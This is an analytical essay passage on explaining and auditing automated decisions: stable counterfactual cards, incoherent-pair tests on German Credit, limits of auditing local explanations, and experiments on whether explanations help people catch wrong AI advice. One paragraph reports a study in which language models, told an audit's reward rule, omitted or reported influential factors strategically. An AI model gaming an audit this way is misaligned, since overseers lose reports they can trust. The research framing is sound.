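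They call a counterfactual stable if there is a range for each feature, with the counterfactual strictly inside it, such that the model approves everyone within those ranges. For a model *f* with approval threshold *t* and a counterfactual *x*ᶜ, this means that there are limits *l* and *u* with

> *l* < *x*ᶜ < *u*, and *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* for every *x* between *l* and *u*.

The explanation is stable around the input if a similar set of ranges exists around the *original* applicant, within which the model refuses every applicant but would approve each one after the same change.

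Günther and colleagues prove that if a model can be any continuous function, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no information about how the model treats other people. For any finite set of other applicants, and any scores chosen for them, some continuous function gives them those scores and also approves the applicant described in the counterfactual. But if the provider guarantees approval throughout a region, that rules out every model that refuses someone there.

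The sample card comes from a decision tree that the researchers trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. This holds as long as she has more than that amount and does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the decision. Another card, for a model that predicts income, recommends getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week. That advice holds only if the person does not go on to a higher degree, a limit few people would have guessed from the counterfactual alone.

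A card for the 62-year-old applicant might read:

> Increasing your savings to 21,000 will be enough, as long as they stay above 20,000 and your income is at least 30,000. Your age will not matter. We refuse other applicants aged 60 or over for the same reason if they have a similar income and savings between 11,000 and 20,000, and give them the same advice.

The card's suggested figure is 21,000 because 20,000 only just meets the rule, and a small bank charge could bring her back below the threshold. She would also learn that her income must not fall, which could affect her plans for retirement. The phrase "aged 60 or over" would give her a reason to ask how the lender treats younger people.

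The lender could easily avoid that phrase, because the definition requires only that some region exists. A card describing "applicants aged 61 to 65" would be just as true and sound like an ordinary description of people like her. A card's claim is broader than a bare counterfactual's, and one contrary case within the stated region would refute it. But the provider still decides how large a region to describe, and an auditor would need many queries, or a look at the model, to confirm that the claim holds throughout the region. Günther and colleagues could read the regions from the branches of their decision trees, which is not possible with most neural networks. They have not tested whether applicants understand the cards and leave that to future user studies.

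## How much can repeated questions to the system reveal?

If the lender let the 62-year-old applicant send one more query, she could find out that her age mattered without a better explanation. She could resubmit her file with the same income of 32,000 and savings of 12,000, changing only her age, to 40. The lender's rule approves that file. Her notice said "your savings are below 20,000", which sounds like a general rule, but such a rule would also refuse a 40-year-old with savings of 12,000. The approval shows that the lender does not apply that rule to everyone. She could not have learned this from the first letter alone, because an honest provider could have sent her the same one.

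What she learns depends on which query she sends. If she entered a 40-year-old applicant with savings of 12,000 and an income of 90,000, the approval would also show that low savings don't always lead to refusal. But the lender could reply that a high income makes up for low savings, and she would have learned nothing about age.

### Incoherent pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but get different decisions. With *l* for the features a provider is willing to name and *h* for those it wants to hide, the inputs (*l*, *h*) and (*l*, *h*′) are an incoherent pair if

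> *C*(*l*, *h*) ≠ *C*(*l*, *h*′).

One such pair proves that a hidden feature affects the decision, because a legitimate rule gives the same decision whenever *l* is the same. Every rule that uses a hidden feature has at least one incoherent pair, since otherwise the decision would depend on *l* alone, so someone who tried every possible input would eventually find one.

In the nightclub example, the club can tell a disguised guest aged 49 that it lets disguised people in, and tell a disguised guest aged 62 that it doesn't. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but if the two guests compare them, they will see that the explanations contradict each other.

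The proof assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same file, that the provider hasn't changed the model between queries, and that the two files match on every feature the provider admits to using. An applicant who applies again a few months later can't be sure of any of these.

Finding no incoherent pair proves much less than finding one. A system with 24 yes-or-no features has 16.8 million possible inputs, and most real features have more than two values. If an auditor tests 300 random pairs and every pair gets matching decisions, the rule of thumb used earlier for error rates gives 95% confidence that the hidden features change the decision in fewer than about 1% of such pairs. At a lender with 500,000 applicants a year, age or sex could still change the decision for nearly 5,000 people.

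### Testing people and testing programs

Campaigners have long tested human decision-makers in this way. To find out whether a bouncer discriminates, they send several people who differ only in skin colour to the door. Researchers test employers similarly, using invented CVs. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* describes an experiment with more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Compared with a distinctively white name, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points.

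A single pair of CVs shows little about a human recruiter, who may have been tired when she read one of them or may already have found someone for the job. If about a quarter of applicants heard back, a tester would need roughly 6,500 applications with each kind of name to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points at the usual significance level. The experiment sent each company only about 770 applications on average, so its results for any one company are much less certain than the overall figure. But one pair is enough to catch a program that treats identical files identically.

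Repeated queries can reveal a lot when they are free, as studies of Italian car insurance show. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), researchers in Padua, Udine and Pittsburgh entered about 2,000 invented drivers into a popular comparison website in 2020 and collected quotes from nine companies. They varied the drivers' gender, birthplace, age, city, car, mileage and claims history. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), a follow-up audit, reports that companies charged drivers born in Laos up to €1,000 more than drivers from Milan with similar profiles, despite rules against such discrimination.

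A loan applicant could not easily use this method. She would have to give a false age on a real application, and each attempt might add an inquiry to her credit report, which could count against her. Le Merrer and Trédan add that online services can limit how many queries a user sends, or ban anyone who sends too many.

A matched pair also tests only the feature the tester thought to vary. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *New report finds educational redlining penalizes borrowers who attended community colleges* describes a test of Upstart, an American lender that uses machine learning. Upstart charged a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. The two applicants differed in university but not in race, so the result is evidence that the university affected the price.

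The later history of the case shows that testing pairs can miss a disparity between groups. NCLC's *Examples of Discrimination* (2025), an appendix from the National Consumer Law Center, reports that Upstart's model did not use race or proxies for it but still approved Black applicants at lower rates. If a model never receives an applicant's race, changing race in the file changes nothing, so an auditor testing such pairs would never find an incoherent one. The auditor would have to compare approval rates between groups to find the difference.

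Group averages can also hide opposite biases that cancel out. In the experiment with invented CVs, men and women heard back about equally often overall, but companies differed widely in which sex they preferred. A single program could likewise favour older people among applicants with low incomes and younger people among those with high incomes. Its approval rates might then be equal across age groups, even though many applicants would have got a different decision at another age. An auditor who wants to find both kinds of fault needs to compare matched pairs of applications as well as group averages.

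### How many pairs a tester would need

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how quickly someone would come across an incoherent pair in practice. They used German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 bank clients with 24 features each, and trained 30 small neural networks to separate good credit risks from bad ones, with an average accuracy of about 77%. They assumed a bank might want to hide four of the features: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. They didn't need explanations, since a pair consists only of inputs and decisions.

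For each network, the researchers set aside 50 clients who were not in its training data. They picked one of these clients at random, set one of the four features to a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100, and repeated this 500 times. The decision changed in 8.09% of cases. Because random values can produce strange clients, which a provider might recognise as tests, the researchers also replaced each client's values with the real values of each of the other 49. This made 2,450 altered files per network. When they replaced all four features together, the decision changed in 4.25% of cases.

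If a share *p* of altered files expose a pair, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 1%, a tester needs

> *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 4.25%, this comes to just over 106, so 107 pairs would be enough. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160, and their other figures are also higher than the formula's.

| Features replaced | Decisions changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence | Figure given by Le Merrer and Trédan |
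|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 490 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 368 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

The figures in the last column are correct for 99.9% confidence, not 99%, once the entries for employment and age are swapped. Using 0.001 instead of 0.01 in the formula gives exactly 160, 301, 368, 490 and 2,555. The error overstates the amount of testing needed by about half, but it doesn't change the overall picture.

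The networks varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation for all four features together was 3.13 percentage points. For a network one standard deviation below the average, only 1.12% of altered files would expose a pair, so a tester would need 409 altered files. But some of the swaps gave a client a value he already had, such as replacing one non-foreigner's status with another's. A tester who always chose a different value would waste fewer queries.

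Discrimination that affects more people is easier to find. Le Merrer and Trédan relate the chance of finding a pair to the disparity ratio α, which is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. American employment regulators have promoted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Suppose that changing an applicant's age from old to young can help her but never hurt her. Then

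> share of pairs that are incoherent = (approval rate when young) × (1 − α).

If a lender approves 50% of a set of files when the applicant is listed as young and 40% when the applicant is listed as old, α is 0.8 and one pair in ten is incoherent. A tester would then need 44 pairs to be 99% confident of finding at least one incoherent pair. If the lender approved 49% of the older versions, the tester would need 459 pairs.

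Le Merrer and Trédan go too far in concluding that the low chance of finding a pair undermines the whole idea of explaining decisions remotely. A refused applicant using an ordinary web form can't realistically submit several hundred queries, but an auditor with automated access could run them in minutes. The applicant also needs far fewer queries, because she wants to know whether age affected the decision about her, not whether it matters somewhere in the model. She can test this with one query about her own file with a different age, or a few if she isn't sure which age to try.

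### When the auditor cannot choose the cases

An association of rejected job applicants may have no way to query the system, so its members can only pool the decisions and explanations they have already received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how many such cases an auditor would need to check whether the explanations match the model. In their setting, the auditor gets a random sample of cases and cannot choose them.

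They define a local explanation as a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to agree with the model inside that region. For the refused applicant, the region might be everyone aged 61 to 63 with an income between 31,000 and 33,000 and savings between 11,000 and 13,000, and the rule might be "refuse". LIME fits this definition because it uses a weighted sum as its simple rule, although it does not report the region. The result doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP's scores come with neither a clear region nor a clear rule.

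If *f* is the model, *g* the simple rule and *R* the region, the explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region about whom the two disagree:

> local loss = P(*g*(*X*) ≠ *f*(*X*) | *X* is in *R*).

The auditor decides how much loss is tolerable, say 20%, and tries to estimate what share of explanations exceed it. How hard this is depends on locality, written λ. The locality of a single explanation is the share of the population that falls inside the region it covers, and the locality of a set of explanations is the smallest such share. A region that contained only the applicant would give a loss of zero, but the explanation would add nothing to the decision. Covering everyone would require a simple rule that could replace the model.

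To check an explanation, an auditor needs to see other people in the region it covers. If a fraction λ of people fall in that region, finding one takes 1/λ random cases on average. Suppose the region around the 62-year-old applicant contains one applicant in 10,000. An auditor who wanted to see 50 of them would need about 500,000 files, a full year's decisions at a large lender. If the region contained one applicant in 100, about 5,000 files would be enough.

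An auditor who checks only one case from each of many regions cannot tell how many of the explanations are accurate enough. If the simple rule is wrong in 10% of the cases, every explanation might be wrong about 10% of the people in its region, which is within the tolerance of 20%, or nine explanations in ten might be perfect and the tenth wrong about everyone. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extended this idea by constructing models that an auditor cannot tell apart without seeing many cases from the same region. The number of cases required rises with the precision the auditor wants.

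They proved that unless the number of cases grows roughly as 1/λ, every auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some models and explanations. They also found a method that is very likely to give an accurate estimate using a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, multiplied by factors that depend on the precision and confidence required. So no method could do much better in the worst case.

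Their example of how small a region can get uses three hollow spheres, one inside the other and all nearly the same size. The space has *d* dimensions, one for each feature, and a third of all cases lie on each sphere. The model gives one answer for the middle sphere and the opposite answer for the other two. This is a simple rule, since it depends only on the distance from the centre, but the spheres are curved and a linear explanation can only draw a flat boundary. For any case on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball-shaped region has to fail in one of two ways. Either it is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in the region, or the region contains at most

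> 3^(1 − *d*)

of all cases. With 10 features, that is one case in 19,683. With 24, the number in German Credit, it is one in about 94 billion, which is more than ten times the number of people alive. No auditor would ever see a second case from that region.

Real loan applicants' data doesn't lie on a sphere, so this figure shows what can happen but doesn't estimate what to expect from real lenders. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect regions to be tiny for photographs, because an explanation that highlights parts of one photograph applies to hardly any other. They are more hopeful about tables with few features. For such tables, the Anchors method, which looks for the largest region where the decision stays mostly the same, can produce explanations that an auditor could check.

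An auditor also needs fewer cases if there is good reason to believe that the model's output can change only at a limited rate as the features change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that, under this assumption, counterfactual explanations carry information about other people. A decision about one applicant then restricts what the model can do with similar ones. The lender's rule breaks the assumption because the decision flips on an applicant's sixtieth birthday, and auditors often most want to find such sharp cut-offs.

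To get around the bound, an auditor needs better access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest providing the full model with its parameters, or even its training data, but leave open exactly what would be needed. Being able to choose inputs would already help a great deal. Instead of waiting for 50 real applicants from a rare region, the auditor could invent 50 and run them through the model, provided they were realistic enough to represent the people who apply.

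Such an auditor would find the explanation in the loan example perfectly accurate. The lender does refuse everyone in the region, because everyone in it is over 60 and has low savings. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an explanation can pass their test and still mislead, as this one does about the role of age. To discover that role, the auditor has to ask the system about applicants outside the region.

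### Which features to check

An auditor with a limited number of queries can use the provider's explanations as a guide. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed in its experiments. The worst cases were much less encouraging, and the benefit varied greatly with the type of explanation. The analysis assumed that the explanations were correct and left incorrect ones to later research.

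Auditors who rely too closely on the explanations when choosing what to check can give providers a reason to leave things out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* for language models that report, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of an input influenced their answer. An auditor checks a part by changing it several times and recording how often the answer changes. The model loses points equal to the squared difference between its report and that frequency. When the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report, honest reports score best.

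When the auditor can make only a few checks and uses them on whatever the report rates highest, an accurate report can score worse than a false one. Suppose that changing someone's employment history changes the answer half the time, and the model accurately reports 0.5. The auditor tries three changes. The answer can't change in exactly half of them, so the accurate report always loses something, about 0.08 points on average. The auditor would not have checked a report of 0, so it would have lost nothing.

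Giving the provider a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because the provider gains by naming factors that had no influence. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing at least some of the checks without looking at the report. If all checks are independent of the report, the provider again does best by reporting honestly. If only some are, they show that the provider does better by reporting honestly than by reporting nothing. This guarantee is weaker because a provider with something to hide would probably leave out one awkward factor and report the others.

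They also told five commercial language models what the rewards were and let them choose how to report. When the auditor's way of picking checks changed, the models almost always switched between reporting honestly and staying silent. A lender's staff have other motives, such as fear of a lawsuit, so the exact figures don't apply to lenders, but the practical lesson does. An auditor who read the 62-year-old's notice and varied only her savings would confirm the notice every time, and might never think to change her age.

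### Letting decision subjects ask

Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects query the system themselves a limited number of times. The idea builds on earlier systems that show people several counterfactuals or let them explore the options. Those systems were meant to help people do better next time, whereas Huang and Grote want to help them contest the decision they have already received.

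Kyle Behm, whose personality test kept him out of low-skilled jobs, could have used one query to check whether a better test result would have got him an interview, and another to check whether a different race would have. The answers could have confirmed his suspicion about the test and ruled out the one about race. If the company had chosen the counterfactual for him, it might have told him that a PhD would have got him the job, which could be true but would be no use in a complaint. Asking their own questions also lets people use what only they know. Behm knew about his illness and his good reports from earlier jobs, which no program for picking counterfactuals could have taken into account.

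Privacy is the main reason to limit the number of queries. With enough answers, someone could copy the model or work out sensitive information about other people. Huang and Grote point to techniques that reduce this risk, but those techniques only work if queries are limited, and fewer queries mean less chance of finding grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote would let the limit depend on what is at stake. That seems sensible, since a refused mortgage justifies more risk to a bank's model than a refused store card.

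A small number of queries runs out quickly, since testing every combination of five protected features takes at least 31, as the earlier example showed. Huang and Grote mention two ways to use a limited number of queries, either starting with the most plausible suspicion or spreading them over different kinds of features. The German Credit results suggest a third. Changing one feature at a time altered the decision in about 1.5% of queries on average across the four features, while changing all four together altered it in 4.25%. Someone with ten queries could therefore change all the protected features first and look for the one responsible only if the decision changed. This can miss cases in which two features have opposite effects that cancel out.

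Providers may also worry that applicants will game the system. If a lender's savings threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100,000, an applicant who halves the range with each query can find it to within 100 in ten queries. She could then borrow the missing amount from a relative for a week and apply again. Huang and Grote fear that better-off people would do this more easily, which could worsen existing inequalities. The risk is smaller for the queries that matter most in a discrimination complaint, such as those about age, because applicants cannot change their age. A lender could let people vary their age and sex freely in queries and limit the number of queries about savings. But that would not help someone like Yaojun, the vegan with a blood disorder, who needs to ask about his diet and medical history.

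A harder problem is that people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare it to seeing a doctor about an unexplained headache. The patient knows more about her own life than anyone, but when the doctor asks what has changed recently, she can't tell which facts are relevant. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it could affect a personality test. The 62-year-old's notice is about savings, and nothing in it would prompt her to use a query on her age.

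Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help, as they do in social services. A case worker who knows the law, the field and the model could ask about Behm's health and suggest the right query. Providers could also publish which features their model relies on most on average, so that people know what to ask about first. An experienced case worker could also draw on what earlier clients' queries revealed, an advantage Huang and Grote touch on when they mention familiarity with previous cases. Twenty clients with ten queries each have 200 between them, about the number needed for 99% confidence of exposing a dependence as strong as the German Credit networks' reliance on being a foreigner. But a case worker employed by the lender might be slow to suggest the question most damaging to it.

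All of this depends on the lender answering queries honestly. A lender could use a rule that includes age for its real decisions and answer test queries with one that doesn't. Finding no incoherent pair would then tell us nothing about the real decisions, unless a cryptographic proof showed that both sets of answers came from the same model. But the lender cannot take back its refusal of the 62-year-old. If a query on her file with a younger age produces an approval, she has grounds to ask for a review, and the lender would have to explain the difference.

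Huang and Grote admit that their proposal costs money and may expose trade secrets, but they don't say how much cost is too much. They object that the alternatives, such as leaving safety checks to independent institutions, take away people's power to act for themselves. Computing would probably cost less than staff. Running 31 variations for each of 500,000 applicants takes 15.5 million model runs, which is little computing for most credit models. If 5,000 refused applicants a year each needed two hours with a case worker, the lender or the state would have to pay for about six full-time posts.

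## Do explanations help people tell right decisions from wrong ones?

Many automated decision systems only make recommendations, and a person such as a loan officer makes the final decision. Providers often show that person an explanation of the recommendation to help them spot mistakes. In most experiments, explanations have made people follow recommendations more often but have done little to help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

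*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 master's students worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight panels to choose from. The students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a short text by a language model or a heat map of the puzzle.

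The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The explanation didn't make them more accurate (48.8%), but it did make them more confident. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence was 3.66 on their own, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

The researchers had told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, a rough figure based on two models' earlier results. The AI did much worse in the cases that tested the students' judgement, which were those where a student's first answer differed from the AI's. The published percentages imply that it was right in 108 of these 206 cases and wrong in 98, so the students' score of 49.8% doesn't necessarily mean they were stubborn. In the 98 cases where the AI was wrong, students gave 33 right answers before seeing the explanation and 33 after. In the other 108, they gave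 70 right answers before and 67 after. These numbers show no benefit from the explanations, though an experiment with only 27 students could have missed a modest one.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers have measured trust in several ways, which can give different results for the same person. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and separated the trust people report from what they do. People can report on a questionnaire how much they trust a system, but they may trust it simply because it tends to agree with them.

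The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of recommendations that a person follows. It includes cases where the person would have made the same decision without the advice. Many experimenters therefore ask for a first decision before showing the advice, then count how often people switch. In the puzzle experiment, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own, and 36% of the time when they were most sure.

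Judging whether people were right to follow advice requires two scores, how often they follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Agreement and switching don't show this. A low score on rejecting wrong advice indicates overreliance. About half of the reviewed experiments used a stricter version, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They measured how often people whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was correct kept it when the advice was wrong.

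An invented example shows why the two scores matter. A loan officer sees 100 recommendations to approve or refuse loans, 80 right and 20 wrong. She then sees another 100 with the same mix, this time with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust rating, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Recommendations she follows | 54 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Right recommendations she follows | 48 of 80 (60%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
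| Wrong recommendations she rejects | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Right final decisions | 62 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Suppose a person makes 100 decisions with advice from a system that is right 80 times. With explanations, she trusts the system more and follows ten percentage points more of its right recommendations, but also ten points more of its wrong ones. She is no better at telling them apart, and makes six more right decisions only because the system is usually right. She could have made 80 right decisions by following it every time without reading anything. If the system were right only half the time and her behaviour changed in the same way, she would make 65 right decisions out of 100 both with and without explanations.

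### Higher agreement with right and wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports results much like those in the table. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from a language model, chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points to 65%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by always following the advice.

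Some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers designed the study so that the final advice was right equally often whether or not these two assessments matched. People followed the advice more often when they saw that the two matched, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The mistake was reasonable, since matching assessments would be a good sign in many real systems, but it shows that extra detail can make people more likely to follow advice without helping them tell whether it is right.

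More persuasive wording doesn't seem to help either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 online participants predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three groups in four also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the increase was smaller with extremely persuasive ones. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

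In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (described in Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*).

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a flaw in earlier studies that credited explanations with better decisions. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more would improve their results. In an experiment on property prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, people were off by an average of $331,000 when working alone and $232,000 with a model's help. The model alone was off by only $200,000.

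Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In a pilot study, the researchers tried highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer. This seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not make them more accurate overall.

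A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that explanations often don't help people any more than seeing the AI's prediction alone. Mishra and colleagues cite another analysis, of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Results from the later experiments, in 2026, are mostly consistent with both analyses.

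### Warnings about limitations and explanations that cite evidence

If people follow explained advice too readily, providers could warn them about the system's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Each prediction came with a heat map and a reliability score. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. The researchers compared people's ratings with the AI's performance on the cases those people saw.

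The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. People who received it differed significantly from the group given the least information on only three of six measures of how well case-by-case trust ratings matched the AI's performance. The set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in this match, while the introductions added about 3%. Part of that gap follows from how the match is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100 for every case, the ratings would match well for a set in which the AI was right 70% of the time and badly for a set in which it was right 50% of the time.

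Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people's ratings became more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. The experiment measured ratings, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether people who received the warning would have rejected more wrong advice.

Explanations that point to specific evidence look more promising. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On the questions where teams could confer, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

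Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. On one question, one of two AIs agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players correctly switched to the less confident AI's answer because its explanation cited the question's text.

These results do not show that citing clues caused the better decisions, because the explanations were not randomly assigned. Agents that cited clues may also have been better at trivia, or may have cited them on easier questions. The best signs that an AI's answer was right were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question in its explanation, but players' choices depended more on surface features such as quotation marks. Explanations were also rarely the deciding factor when teams revised an answer. An analyst who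 watched the recordings attributed 55% of these decisions to agreement between the AIs and 4% to an explanation.

### Answers that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the recommended answer is correct. For example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but if a program draws the path it found, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

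Highlighting part of a text can let people check some answers but not others. Someone who asks where Einstein was born can check the answer "Ulm" if the program highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But highlighting cheerful phrases in a film review does not show that the review is positive, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible.

On Fok and Weld's view, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for judging a single decision. A program might find the exit of a maze by one method and draw a path to it afterwards. The drawing would not show how the program found the exit, but the path would still lead there. Conversely, a loan officer could not tell from a faithful list of several hundred weights in a credit model whether an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for the different task of finding faults in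 a model.

They support the theory with 29 results from earlier studies. They classified 24 of these as cases where the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer. In 21 of the 24, people with the AI's help did no better than whichever of the two performed better alone. In the other three they did better, but they also did so when given only the AI's answer and confidence score, without an explanation. In all five cases where people could check the answer, they did better with the AI than either did alone.

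In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one, so explanations should reduce overreliance if they make checking easy enough. They tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 people, who tried to find which of four exits was the correct way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path to it.

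Showing the path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or, contrary to the researchers' expectations, 25 by 25. In the other experiments, overreliance fell when explanations were easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right", and when people earned more money for correct answers. So people can spot wrong advice if checking is easy enough and worth the effort. The mazes were a favourable case, however, because every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly went through a wall, whereas a wrong recommendation about a loan can come with a sensible explanation.

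The results on used cars and incomes also fit the theory, since an explanation can't prove that a price is fair or that a stranger earns a certain amount. Logic questions are a harder test of the theory. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from a language model that were right on six. Students who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, more than the model's own 60%. They followed 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% for students without explanations, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5%. The groups had only 20 students each, and the identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors look like a copying mistake, so the gain in accuracy is the safer finding.

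The theory seems to explain this success, because a reader can check a logical argument step by step. Yet Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions and found no added benefit from explanations, and Fok and Weld classified that study as one in which people could not check the answer. Cohen and colleagues gave another group the expert-written explanations from the Bansal study, and that group got 55.5% right. Perhaps the newer explanations were easier to check, but if researchers decide that only after seeing the results, no result can disprove the theory. They need to measure beforehand how hard explanations are to check, for example by timing how long people take to find a planted error. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest, because they chose the size of the mazes and the type of explanation in advance.

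In lending, the theory suggests that explanations will help people catch data errors more than wrong predictions about repayment. If an explanation lists savings of 12,000, a loan officer can compare that figure with a bank statement in a minute and catch a wrong entry. She can't check in the same way whether the applicant will repay, because two applicants can have identical files and one may repay and the other default.

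Fok and Weld point out that if experimenters judged a loan officer's reliance on a system by outcomes, following the same advice would count as appropriate for an applicant who repays and as a mistake for an identical one who defaults. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the system in cases where it is likely to do better than she would, much as approving a loan can be justified by the available evidence even if the borrower defaults. By that standard, some of the apparent overreliance in experiments on predicting incomes or exam results may have been sensible. The standard would not excuse the errors in mazes and logic puzzles, where people could have worked out the right answer.

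### Loan officers and applicants

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, and seven experiments used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Unlike an online participant who judges 20 strangers for a few dollars, a loan officer knows the field, can ask for more documents, and may have to answer for a bad loan. She may check more carefully because more is at stake, as the maze experiment with higher pay suggests, or less carefully because she has fifty files to finish that day.

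Mistakes may also be much rarer in her work than in experiments, where researchers often make the AI wrong in 20% to 40% of cases to get enough errors to study. An officer whose system is wrong in 2% of cases might see about 50 good recommendations for every bad one, and could easily stop checking for errors.

Even skilled people can misjudge when to rely on an AI. Gor and colleagues found that some strong trivia teams relied too little on their AI teammates. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. A better test would use professionals doing their usual work. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a test in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real past transactions. Researchers who already knew which transactions were fraudulent compared the analysts' performance with different explanations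 against a baseline. Even such a test would need to run for months to show whether analysts learn when to distrust the system.

The experiments are even less informative about the people subject to the decisions. A refused applicant has to choose whether to contest a decision, rather than whether to follow the system's advice, and she usually wants the decision to be wrong. She may spot errors in her file that no online participant could, but she doesn't see other cases that would help her learn how often the system is wrong.

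For her, the two useful scores would be how often people contest wrong refusals and how often they accept right ones. Suppose a lender refuses 900 people rightly and 100 wrongly, and one in ten of each group complains. If a more convincing explanation halves complaints in both groups, the lender receives 50 complaints instead of 100. Only five of the wrongly refused people would then complain, down from ten, though the lender might take the overall drop as a sign that applicants trust its decisions more. The 62-year-old's notice could discourage complaints in this way, because it is plausible but leaves out her age.

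## Does questioning a system in dialogue improve people's judgement of it?

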